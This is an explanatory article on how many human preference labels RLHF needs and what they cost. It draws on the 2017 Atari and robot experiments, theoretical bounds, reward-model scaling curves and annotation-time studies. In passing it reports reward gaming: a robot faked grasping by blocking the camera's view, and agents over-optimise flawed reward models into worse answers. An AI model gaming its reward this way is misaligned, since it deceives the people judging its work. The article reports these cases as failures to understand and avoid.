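# The practical costs of human feedback for preference learning

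## What preference labels are and where their cost comes from

Preference learning trains an AI system from human judgements about which of two behaviours is better. It suits tasks in which people can recognise a good result but cannot easily define one in a form a computer can use. Researchers first developed it for robots and games. Companies later adopted it for language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgements take people's time, so anyone planning to use the method has to work out how many the task needs and what each one costs.

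A fairly small study from 2017 is the easiest place to see how preference labels work and what they cost. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and programs that play Atari games using people's choices between short clips. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports how many choices they collected, how many seconds each one took and roughly what the labour was worth.

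### States, actions and rewards

One of their robots was the Hopper, a single jointed leg that jumps through a simulated world. The Hopper's *state* at any moment is the position and speed of each of its parts, and the *state space* is the set of all its possible states. The agent (the program that controls the robot) reads the state and picks an *action*, which for the Hopper is how hard to twist each joint. That produces a new state, and the agent picks again. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task, and the *horizon* is the number of steps in it. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory.

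Ordinary reinforcement learning also needs a reward, which is a number the agent receives after each step. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. Somebody has to write the formula for that number, and *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) points out that this takes training and skill that the person who wants the task done may not have. A formula for running can simply use distance covered, but one for a backflip is harder to write. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers spent two hours on a backflip formula that multiplied the robot's backward roll by a weighted mix of height, joint effort and backward slide. The robot did flip, but less elegantly than one that learned from human choices, which took less than an hour of an annotator's time.

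### The training loop

In the 2017 system, the agent acted in the simulator and produced trajectories while a program cut pairs of segments from them and showed each pair to a person, the *annotator*, as two clips of one to two seconds. The annotator had four buttons, which Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) reproduce from the screen in *Learning through human feedback*: left is better, right is better, tie, and can't tell. Each question is called a *comparison*, and the recorded answer is a *preference label*. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left "can't tell" answers out of the data, although the annotator had spent time on them.

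Meanwhile, the third process used the labels to fit a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number. It adjusted the network until the numbers, added up over each clip, tended to be higher for the clips people preferred than for the ones they didn't choose. The agent then trained on those numbers as it would have on a hand-written reward. This changed its behaviour, which produced new clips, and the cycle repeated.

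Repeating the cycle of labelling and training affects cost, because early labels become less useful as the agent's behaviour changes. In the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained agent acting at random, and the rest at a decreasing rate as training went on. When they tried collecting every label at the beginning, the reward model had to extrapolate to behaviour that nobody had judged. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. Annotators therefore had to be available during training, and the contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet.

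### From a choice to a number

A preference label records only which clip won. To get from there to a numerical reward, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Add up the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip A and call the total R(A); do the same for clip B. The model then gives the probability that a person prefers A:

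P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

Suppose each clip has three steps. The reward model assigns the steps of A the values 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, which sum to 2.0, and the steps of B the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which sum to 1.0. The gap is 1.0, so the formula gives the annotator about a 73% chance of choosing A. A gap of zero would give a 50% chance, and a gap of 3 would give about 95%. Training applies a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual answer. The penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B, so a surprising answer changes the network more than an expected one.

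Only the difference between the totals matters, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. Totals of 5 and 4 would give the same 73% as totals of 2 and 1. A single label carries roughly one bit of information. It shows which total is higher, but estimating the size of the gap takes many labels, some of which disagree.

The plain formula also predicts almost no mistakes when the gap is wide, but real annotators occasionally press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. This lowers the prediction in the example from 73% to about 71% and limits predictions to at most 95%, however large the gap.

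### What the experiments cost

The team collected 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average, and at 4 seconds each, 700 answers take about 47 minutes. The seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each. Human time across the experiments ranged from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and the 5-hour figure is consistent with an Atari game at a little over 3 seconds per answer. Three behaviours with no existing score needed fewer comparisons than the games: 900 for the backflip, 800 for a two-legged runner moving along on one leg, and about 1,300 for driving level with other cars in the racing game Enduro.

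With 700 labels, the robots performed nearly as well as those trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results on the games were more mixed. On Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true reward, because annotators gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, but on Qbert it never got past the first level. The evidence is thin by later standards, since each human-labelled result was a single run and the researchers themselves labelled two of the eight robot tasks and all three of the new behaviours.

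They also ran the same tasks with *synthetic labels*, which came from a program that could see the true reward. On the robот tasks, a human label ranged from half as useful as a synthetic label to equally useful, and on many of the games 5,500 human labels did about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that most robotics papers on preference learning still use synthetic labels to save money. A label count taken from such a paper is probably too low for a project that uses human labelers.

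Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, lists the 2017 work among the early breakthrough experiments. Later researchers applied the method to summarising text and following instructions, and then ChatGPT made it famous.

### Why nobody scored every step

Training a second network reduces the time a person must spend watching the agent. Researchers had already trained agents on smaller problems by having a person watch and press a button for good or bad at each step. The Atari agents trained for 50 million steps, and the clips play at fifteen steps a second. Judging every step would therefore take about 925 hours, or 23 working weeks, for one game.

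People also can't judge fifteen steps a second. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, measured 1.66 seconds for a label on a single moment in a simulated driving game. At that pace, labelling 50 million steps would take some 23,000 hours, more than eleven years of full-time work. The reward model avoids this problem because it trains on a small fraction of the steps and then supplies a reward for every step. A set of 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contains 275,000 steps, about half of one per cent of the agent's 50 million.

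### The cost identity

The price of any collection of labels breaks down the same way:

cost = comparisons × judgements per comparison × hours per judgement × hourly price, plus overhead

For one of the robot tasks, at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, the labeling cost is 700 × 1 × (4 ÷ 3,600) × $7.25, or about $5.60 before overhead. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues calculated that 5,000 labels took about 5 hours and cost about $36. Renting the computer for the same run cost about $25. Because the two costs were so close, they thought further savings on labels would soon matter little. Leike and colleagues, however, writing about the same experiments, expected that the number of pairs, several hundred to several thousand, would have to fall before the method could work on real-world problems.

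The number of answers needed and the time each takes are not independent. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which deals with robots that work alongside people, likewise measures effort by both, and reports that quick good-or-bad ratings save effort per answer but leave the robot needing more answers. The driving experiments measured this trade-off. Labels on single moments took 1.66 seconds each, and the best agent trained on them needed 2,205, about 61 minutes in all. Comparisons of clips took 7.09 seconds each, and the best agent trained on them needed 500, about 59 minutes. Although these totals were nearly identical, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that from about twenty minutes of feedback onwards, comparisons gave clearly better driving for the same time spent.

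In 2017 every factor happened to be small, for reasons that belonged to the tasks.

The robot tasks needed only hundreds of comparisons because each had a single, simple goal, with a true reward that was a simple function of distances, positions and speeds. The games took nearly eight times as many labels. Their reward model had to work from the screen image, and a larger state space generally requires more labels. Simulation also helped because it produced new behaviour quickly and with almost no effort. The backflip agent gathered about 70 hours of experience, much faster than real time, while the annotator worked for less than an hour.

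One judgement per comparison was enough because the instructions left little room for disagreement. For the Hopper, the better clip was the one in which the robot's centre moved further to the right or, if the distances were about equal, the one in which its centre was higher. Even so, the researchers suspected that labelling errors and inconsistency between contractors explained part of the shortfall on the games.

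Each judgement took seconds because the goal was visible in a second or two of video. The team told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there. In tests on the robots, the team would have needed far more comparisons of single frames to reach the same result. Very short clips saved little time because annotators first had to work out what they were looking at. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in line with clip length, so the team chose the shortest length at which this held. In earlier methods, people compared whole trajectories, which Christiano and colleagues estimated would take about ten times as much human time per label.

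Many tasks do not fit into a two-second clip. The researchers guessed that the failure on Qbert occurred because short clips of that game are confusing. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had robots fold shorts and lay a table. They argue that two segments of such a task may come from different stages, which makes them hard to compare. They showed annotators complete attempts instead. Clips can also mislead annotators. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only looked like grasping. The researchers had to draw thick white lines into the scene so that annotators could judge depth.

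The hourly price was low because the work required no special knowledge. The contractors' only training was a one- or two-sentence description of each task and, for the Atari games, five minutes of play beforehand. The hourly price is higher for tasks that only an expert can judge.

Overhead was also small, or at least small enough to be left out of the $36. There was no physical robot to reset or repair. Someone had to build the interface and write the instructions, and the contractors occasionally waited a minute or two when the server ran out of clips. Overhead is much larger with language models. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones. The buyer has to find a supplier, agree on long and detailed instructions, and take delivery in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer can also expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the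 later ones because the quality is not yet good enough.

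## Estimating how many labels a large state space needs

The number of comparisons is the first factor in the cost, and planners have to estimate it before labelling starts. The 2017 experiments used 700 comparisons for a simulated robot and 5,500 for an Atari game, but neither number transfers directly to a warehouse robot or a language model. Proofs of how many comparisons a task can require as its state space grows give enormous numbers, while measurements of how reward models improve with more labels give fairly modest ones. Most of the difference comes from how much a label about one situation reveals about others.

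### When nothing carries over between states

In the least favourable case it reveals nothing. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, analysed a task with S states and A possible actions in each, where the agent has to learn the best action for every state separately. They set a target accuracy, ε. The learned policy must, with high probability, earn an expected total reward within ε of what the best policy earns, on a scale where the best total is at most 1. In the worst case, every method then needs at least on the order of

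SA / ε²

comparisons. Their own algorithm needs on the order of H²SA/ε², times a factor that grows with the logarithm of S, where H is the horizon.

Annotators can find the best action in each state by comparing trajectories that start there with different actions. Suppose one action beats another 60% of the time, an edge of 0.1 over an even match. After n comparisons, the observed share of wins still varies by about 1/(2√n) through luck. With 4 comparisons that is 25 percentage points, much larger than the edge. With 100 it is 5 points, and the better action starts to stand out. In general, detecting an edge of ε takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε². Comparisons in one state don't help rank the actions in another, so the task needs that many for each of the SA pairs of state and action.

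The algorithm runs these contests backwards, starting by finding the best action for every state at the last step. It then moves back one step at a time, trying each action and completing the trajectory with the best actions it has already found for the later steps. Small mistakes add up over H steps, so it has to settle each contest to within ε/H. The inverse square of that tolerance is H²/ε², which accounts for the extra H².

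Xu and colleagues assume that annotators can compare partial trajectories that start from the same state, and that a state which occurs at one step never occurs at another. The H² result also requires consistent margins: if policy A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must beat C at least as often as it beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. Their most important assumption is that the better policy wins more than half of its comparisons, by a margin that grows with its advantage in average reward. This assumption can fail in tasks with rare, large rewards. In their example, one policy earns 1 in a tenth of its attempts and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, but an annotator who always picks the trajectory with the higher reward will prefer the second policy's trajectory nine times out of ten. Collecting more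 labels of this kind would only make the planner more likely to choose the wrong policy.

A small grid task whose state consists of three variables with ten values each has 1,000 states. With four actions and ε = 0.1, SA is 4,000 and 1/ε² is 100, so the lower bound is 400,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. At 4 seconds each, these take about 444 hours, which is eleven weeks of full-time work and about $3,200 at the US minimum wage. If the horizon is 10, the algorithm's guarantee is 100 times higher, at 40 million comparisons before including its logarithmic factor. Halving ε multiplies both comparison counts by four.

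Adding variables is much worse. A fourth variable with ten values, such as battery charge, multiplies both the number of states and the number of labels by ten.

| Ten-valued variables | States | Comparisons (SA/ε²) | Hours at 4 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 400,000 | 444 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4 million | 4,444 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 40 million | 44,444 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 400 million | 444,444 |

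The last row comes to more than 200 working years, but the table is a poor forecast for most real tasks. The Hopper has infinitely many states, because its positions and speeds vary continuously, yet it needed only 700 comparisons. The table does show what happens when many variables matter to the reward and combine in arbitrary ways.

### When the reward depends on a few features

A reward model can do better because the things people care about usually depend on only part of the state. Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum of d known features, such as speed, height and distance from an obstacle. The annotators' answers then only have to pin down the weights, and a label from one state helps in every state with similar features. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the number of human labels in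 this case grows as

κ²d² / ε²

apart from logarithms and factors for the horizon and the size of the features. Neither S nor A appears in it. They assume that the features are known in advance, that the reward really is a weighted sum of them, and that annotators answer according to the Bradley–Terry model.

The symbol κ is one divided by the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the widest possible gap in reward between two trajectories, so it grows as the curve flattens. At a gap of zero, the slope is 1/4 and κ is 4. At a gap of 5, about 99.3% of answers favour the same trajectory, so another answer adds very little information about the size of the gap, and κ is about 150. The bound contains κ squared, so it is about 1,400 times higher for a gap of 5 than for gaps close to zero.

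With ten features, total rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 260,000 labels, again ignoring constants. This is not far below the 400,000 for the small grid, but it does not depend on the number of states. Such bounds are more useful for showing what affects the number of labels than for predicting it. The formula's advantage also depends on having few features. If every combination of state and action in the grid gets its own feature, d is 4,000 and the formula gives a far larger number than the bound for separate contests.

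The size of the state space still matters. The algorithm first explores without any annotator to learn how the environment responds to actions. It then picks pairs of policies whose features differ in ways that earlier pairs did not cover, and only afterwards shows the resulting trajectories to people. When the environment is a table of states, the number of trajectories in Zhan and colleagues' analysis grows with the square of the number of states, S. Each trajectory takes little computing in a simulator, but on a physical robot someone has to supervise and reset the machine every time.

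Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, reached a similar result for rewards that need not be weighted sums. Their program keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the agent needs a reward for a new trajectory, the program checks whether the functions in the set give it roughly the same value. If they do, the program uses that value without asking annotators. Otherwise, annotators repeatedly compare the trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory, and the program discards the functions that don't fit their answers.

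The number of questions depends on how often the remaining functions can disagree, which theorists measure with the *eluder dimension*. For a weighted sum, this is roughly the number of features. The number of questions doesn't depend on how many trajectories the agent needs for training. In the basic version, it grows with at least the square of the eluder dimension. A more specialised algorithm reduces this to linear growth, but the number of questions then also rises with the difficulty of learning how the environment behaves.

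These results require the true reward to be in the initial set and the researchers to know the curve that links a reward gap to the annotators' answers. Wang and colleagues also proved that it can be impossible to identify the best policy if annotators never make mistakes. Their answers then show which of two trajectories has the higher reward, but not by how much, which is the same difficulty as in the example of the rare payoff.

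Some rewards vary smoothly over a continuous space but follow no simple formula, so they fall between the table and the short list of features. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) proves that for such rewards, the policy's average shortfall shrinks as comparisons accumulate, at a rate that depends on the reward's smoothness and the total number of state and action dimensions. With a smoothness of 2.5 in the paper's formula, halving the guaranteed shortfall takes about 33 times as many comparisons in two dimensions and about a billion times as many in ten. A real system may do much better than its guarantee, but smoothness alone isn't enough to keep the number of comparisons manageable in a large state space.

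Most of the saving therefore comes from knowing which features matter. In practice, a neural network reward model has to find them itself, either from the labels or from earlier training on other data. Pavlovic and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Lee and Oh that the number of features in a common type of linear model can grow with the state space. A planner who assumes ten features for a task that has a thousand will badly underestimate how many labels it needs, because the first formula squares the number of features, d.

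### Coverage, rare states and long horizons

Even when the reward model uses the right features, annotators have to see examples in which those features vary. If no clip shows a car leaving the road, the model's score for leaving the road will be a guess. *Coverage* describes how well the labelled examples represent the behaviours on which the reward model will later be used. Theorists measure it by dividing how often the new policy produces each behaviour by how often that behaviour occurs in the labelled data, then taking the largest ratio. The number of labels required by the theoretical guarantees rises in proportion to this ratio.

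The ratio between how often something occurs in the new behaviour and how often it occurs in the labelled data can be much larger for whole trajectories than for single actions in single states. Consider a ten-step task with two actions at each step, in which the state is simply the step number. The labelled data come from an agent that picks at random, and the trained agent always goes left. At each step, the trained agent goes left twice as often as the random agent, so the ratio for single actions is 2. The random agent goes left ten times in a row with a probability of one in 1,024, so the ratio for that whole trajectory is 1,024. At twenty steps, the trajectory ratio exceeds a million, while the ratio for single actions is still 2.

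Many earlier analyses used the larger ratio because annotators judge whole trajectories. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the smaller ratio is enough. Preference data therefore only needs to cover the individual state-action pairs that the new policy will use, and the number of extra labels this requires grows only as a power of the horizon.

Their argument starts from the worry that a reward model could score whole trajectories correctly for the wrong reasons, with an overestimate in the first half cancelling an underestimate in the second. When many trajectories pass through the same state, the data combines different beginnings with different endings. Errors that cancel in one combination don't cancel in another, and the totals come out wrong. A model that gets the totals right on such data must therefore have fairly stable errors before and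 after every state that appears often in the data. The model can't make large errors on a new policy that moves through those states, even in an order that nobody has labelled.

This helps with a robot, because many trajectories pass through the same positions, but it helps much less with a language model. If the state is the entire text so far, no two different texts pass through the same state, and Jia and colleagues point out that the two ratios become essentially the same. The same reasoning applies to a language-model agent whose state is the full record of its messages and tool calls. Generalisation there has to come from features the network has learned, for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

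Rare states require many labels under either definition. Suppose a dangerous situation occurs in one attempt out of a thousand. If the planner draws pairs of attempts at random, about one pair in 500 will contain it, so getting 100 comparisons that involve the danger takes about 50,000 in total. Staging the situation takes far fewer comparisons where a simulator allows it. Otherwise the agent has to get there on its own. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) describes this as a central difficulty, because the learner can't choose a state and get a trajectory through it. The paper's bounds likewise depend on the number of features and not on the number of states. Some methods with proven guarantees search for the most informative pair of policies, but the search is computationally intractable even in small tabular tasks. Using a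 collection of existing trajectories avoids the search only if the collection is already diverse enough.

Coverage also gets worse during training because the policy moves away from the behaviour that annotators saw. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) reported this problem in Pong when all the labels were collected at the start. A planner should therefore save some of the labels for behaviour that appears later in training.

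Long horizons also raise the number of labels needed. The bound grows with the square of the horizon for Xu and colleagues' algorithm and with its cube in Jia and colleagues' theorem. In Zhan and colleagues' theorem, with all the terms filled in, it grows with the fifth power, so doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by 32. The three analyses scale the rewards differently, so these powers are hard to compare. If every step earns some reward, a long horizon also widens the possible gap in total reward between two trajectories, and κ grows exponentially with that gap.

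Zhan and colleagues suggest avoiding the wide gaps by comparing two actions in the same state instead of two whole trajectories. One action rarely makes as much difference as a whole trajectory, so the answers stay on the steep part of the curve. But the annotator then has to judge how well each action would turn out if the agent played perfectly afterward, which is much harder than judging which of two finished trajectories went better.

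### How reward models improve with more labels

Measurements on language models give lower numbers than the theory, partly because the reward model starts as a language model that has already learned a great deal from text. Clean curves from human labels are scarce because collecting enough labels is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from earlier work on human preferences. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of them.

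Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Collecting four times as many labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times did not. Larger models needed nearly as many comparisons as small ones before they started to improve, although the researchers warned that this contradicted some of their other results and might be peculiar to the setup. It would be unwise to judge a project by a pilot of a few hundred comparisons.

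The most detailed curve is from September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took 1,000 varied prompts from a public site where people compare chatbots, generated 600 answers to each, and arranged them in 300 pairs per prompt. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled the pairs. They then trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, let each one pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and recorded the highest true reward (the gold model's score) it could reach. The results followed

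best true reward = a + b√(ln M)

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants fitted to the data. For their smallest reward model this formula explained 99.2% of the variation. A formula that grows with ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%. Growth in proportion to √M explained only 80%, and growth in proportion to M only 57%.

Such a curve flattens quickly. The first tenfold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 6,000, gives about 41% of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000. Each further tenfold increase adds a little less than the one before. The curve had the same shape with larger reward models and with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. All these labels came from a model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Gains from synthetic labels may also level off sooner than gains from human ones,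 as *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) found when it compared the two at equal budgets.

Results from much larger collections indicate that the curve depends on what the reward model has to judge. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange as free preference labels, which gave them 15 million pairs. They trained language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and measured the models' errors on twelve test sets. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, errors fell steadily as data increased. On questions with a known correct answer, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones. On tests of subjective preference, there was no trend. The team attributes this to some of these tests rewarding a style, such as longer answers, while the model becomes more neutral toward style as it sees more data.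 More labels of the same kind won't fix a mismatch between what the labels express and what the test measures.

The source of the labels can matter as much as their number. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. It scored 84.4 on the benchmark RewardBench with data from Stack Exchange, 77.0 with Reddit and 69.0 with Quora. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board did about as well as the one trained on the whole site, which suggests that a language model can carry some preferences over from a narrow subject to a broad one. When the team fine-tuned on human datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples, starting from the forum-trained model helped most where human labels were scarce, with gains of more than 10% on some tests. Free forum data can therefore reduce the number of labels that a project has to buy.

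The choice of test also affects how large the gain from more data appears. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs, kept 26 million after checking, and trained a series of reward models on them. Their new model with 8 billion parameters scored 93.7 on RewardBench, compared with 93.1 for the earlier Skywork model of the same size. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the new model scored 79.3 and the old one 69.1. Part of that gain may be due to a different base model, and the team credits careful selection of the data as well as its quantity.

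### What happens when an agent trains too hard on few labels

A reward model's accuracy on a test set is only part of what matters, because the agent is trained to produce whatever scores highest. A reward model trained on few labels makes more errors, and it gives some of its highest scores to bad answers. As training raises the agent's score, the true quality of its answers first rises and then falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

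The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Let D be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward follows

R = D(α − βD)

where α describes how fast quality rises at first and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. The curve peaks at D = α/(2β), where the reward is α²/(4β). They chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

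If α is 1 and β is 0.2, true reward peaks at 1.25 when n, the number of answers to pick from, is about 1,400. Doubling β to 0.4 lowers the best n to 12 and halves the peak reward. A worse reward model therefore reduces both the achievable reward and how far anyone can safely optimise. In the experiments, more labels gave higher true reward and less over-optimisation, although α and β didn't follow a simple formula based on the number of labels.

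Part of the loss is ordinary noise. If a score is the true reward plus random error with the same variance, half of any gain in score is due to error, and more labels reduce that share. Such noise would slow the improvement in true reward but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues observed reversals, so their reward models must also have had other kinds of error. Poor coverage is a likely source, because optimisation leads the agent to answers unlike those people judged.

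Under Aouad and colleagues' theory, one should optimise only as hard as the labels allow, with the KL divergence growing with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is close to ln n − 1, so n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of labels. If 2,000 comparisons support picking from 50 answers, 20,000 should support about 500. Optimising less than this wastes labels, and optimising more risks the decline.

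Other safeguards help, but they don't replace the labels. Gao and colleagues found that penalising the agent for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the true reward available at a given distance. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation, and this benefit added to that of more training data. A team that can't afford more labels can stop training sooner if it has an independent way to tell when true quality starts to fall. That requires a few fresh human judgements of the agent's latest behaviour, which should be included in the label estimate from the beginning.

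### Estimating the number from a pilot

Neither the theory nor other people's datasets show how many labels a new task needs, so the practical approach is to buy a small batch and measure how fast the reward model improves as labels are added. Gao and colleagues' results suggest a pilot of several thousand comparisons for a language model. The team sets aside about 1,000 of them as a test set, trains reward models on subsets of the rest, say 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 comparisons, and tests each model on the same test set. Repeating this with different random selections shows how much of the measured improvement is due to chance.

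Suppose accuracy on the test set is 62% with 1,000 comparisons and 66% with 4,000. Aouad and colleagues' formula is the best available basis for extending the curve, but they fitted it to the best true reward, so applying it to accuracy is an assumption. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that the two are linked, since reward models with equal error on held-out data tended to hold up equally well under optimisation. Between 1,000 and 4,000 comparisons, √(ln M) rises from 2.63 to 2.88 and accuracy rises by 4 points. Reaching 70% would require another rise of 0.25, to 3.13, or about 18,000 comparisons in total. Reaching 74% would require about 94,000.

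The other formula that fitted well, which uses ln M instead of its square root, gives 16,000 comparisons for 70% and 64,000 for 74%. The two formulas agree closely when extrapolated a little and differ more when extrapolated further, so extrapolating by a factor of four or five is safer than by a factor of twenty.

Errors in the pilot matter even more. With 1,000 test comparisons, a measured accuracy of 66% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the true accuracy at 4,000 comparisons were 65%, the first formula would give about 53,000 comparisons to reach 70%, but if it were 67%, fewer than 10,000 would be enough. Testing every model on the same comparisons removes some of this error, because an unusually hard test set lowers all the points together. Adding the next thousand labels to the test set is often more useful than extending the curve slightly.

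The formulas also rise without limit, but real accuracy has a ceiling that depends on how consistent the annotators are, and no number of labels will reach a target above it. Not all curves are smooth, either. In Wang and colleagues' largest model, the error dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier part of the curve. Plotting a separate curve for each kind of question, such as factual accuracy and style, will show whether any of them has already stopped improving.

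For a robot or a game, the trained agent's performance is the more useful measure, and the team can run much of the pilot in a simulator. The team writes a reward formula for a similar but simpler task, uses it to generate synthetic labels, trains agents on different numbers of them, and notes how many an agent needs to succeed. In the 2017 robot tasks, human labels were sometimes only half as effective as synthetic ones, so doubling the synthetic count gives a cautious first estimate.

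A pilot curve only applies to behaviour like that in the pilot. After the first round of training, the team should have annotators compare a few hundred pairs from the new agent and test the reward model on them. If it scores 70% on the old test set but 60% on the new pairs, the existing labels don't cover the new behaviour well enough, and the next labels should come from that behaviour.

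## Estimating how long each judgement takes

A comparison can take anywhere from a few seconds to most of a working day, so the number of comparisons alone doesn't determine the cost. The time depends on how much material the annotator has to review and how hard it is to check. In the experiments reported in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), annotators answered in 3 to 5 seconds because the clips showed everything they needed. An annotator who has to read a contract, open a spreadsheet or follow an agent through a hundred steps needs much longer.

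### From short clips to finished work

Reading speed gives a first estimate for text. Adults read English at roughly 240 words a minute, so two chatbot answers of 150 words each take about 75 seconds to read once, not counting the time spent deciding which is better. That is at least 15 times as long as it takes to judge a pair of clips.

Long texts take much longer to judge. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to summarise whole books. A book of 100,000 words takes about seven hours to read, and someone who hasn't read it can't tell whether a summary is accurate. The team therefore had the model summarise short passages and then summarise the summaries, so that annotators had only a short text to read for most judgements.

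In practice, annotators skim. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 lawyers judge AI-written legal documents, such as a checklist for a share offering or a reply to the other side's brief. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes. Yet in about half of the comparisons, one document was longer than the other by some 600 words or more, and those extra words alone take two and a half minutes to read. The comparisons were quick partly because each lawyer compared all three pairs of three versions of a document, and so had already seen both documents in the last pair. A project that shows two new documents in every comparison should expect to pay for more than 1.92 minutes.

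Work that comes as a set of files takes even longer to judge. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, with experts from each occupation as judges. The expert read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more finished pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced each one. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. A task could have up to 17 reference files, and the experts also justified their rankings in detail. The team collected nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks for each model. At one hour each, those 1,980 comparisons amount to about a year of full-time work per model.

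### Agent trajectories

Several teams have recorded how long people take to label the trajectories of language-model agents. The labels record whether the agent succeeded, or where it went wrong and how. None of the teams collected preferences, so their times are for one careful reading, whereas a preference between two trajectories requires two.

Judging only success or failure takes about 15 minutes. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues collected screen recordings of people using office and design software, with a median of 121 steps per recording. A contractor's staff checked 850 recordings against instructions that each recording almost satisfied, and the contractor billed 212.5 hours. That is exactly 15 minutes each, which looks more like a standard allowance than a measured time. The figure is still plausible, because the recordings last about 12 minutes on average.

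Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reached a similar figure by a different method in *OSReward*. Three annotators independently read each trajectory, including every screenshot, every action and the agent's reasoning, and two senior reviewers resolved their disagreements. The work took roughly 800 hours and produced 1,019 labelled trajectories of up to 100 steps. That comes to about 47 minutes per trajectory, or at most 16 minutes for each of the three readings.

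Locating the error takes longer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave three experts 184 failed trajectories from teams of cooperating agents. The experts had to find the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and name the agent that made it. They divided the trajectories among themselves, discussed the uncertain ones until they agreed, and then checked one another's labels. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, a total of 84.3, or about 27 minutes per trajectory. Long trajectories probably take more time than this average. The team ran its most elaborate system on only 30 questions from GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, because that system's long trajectories were hard to annotate.

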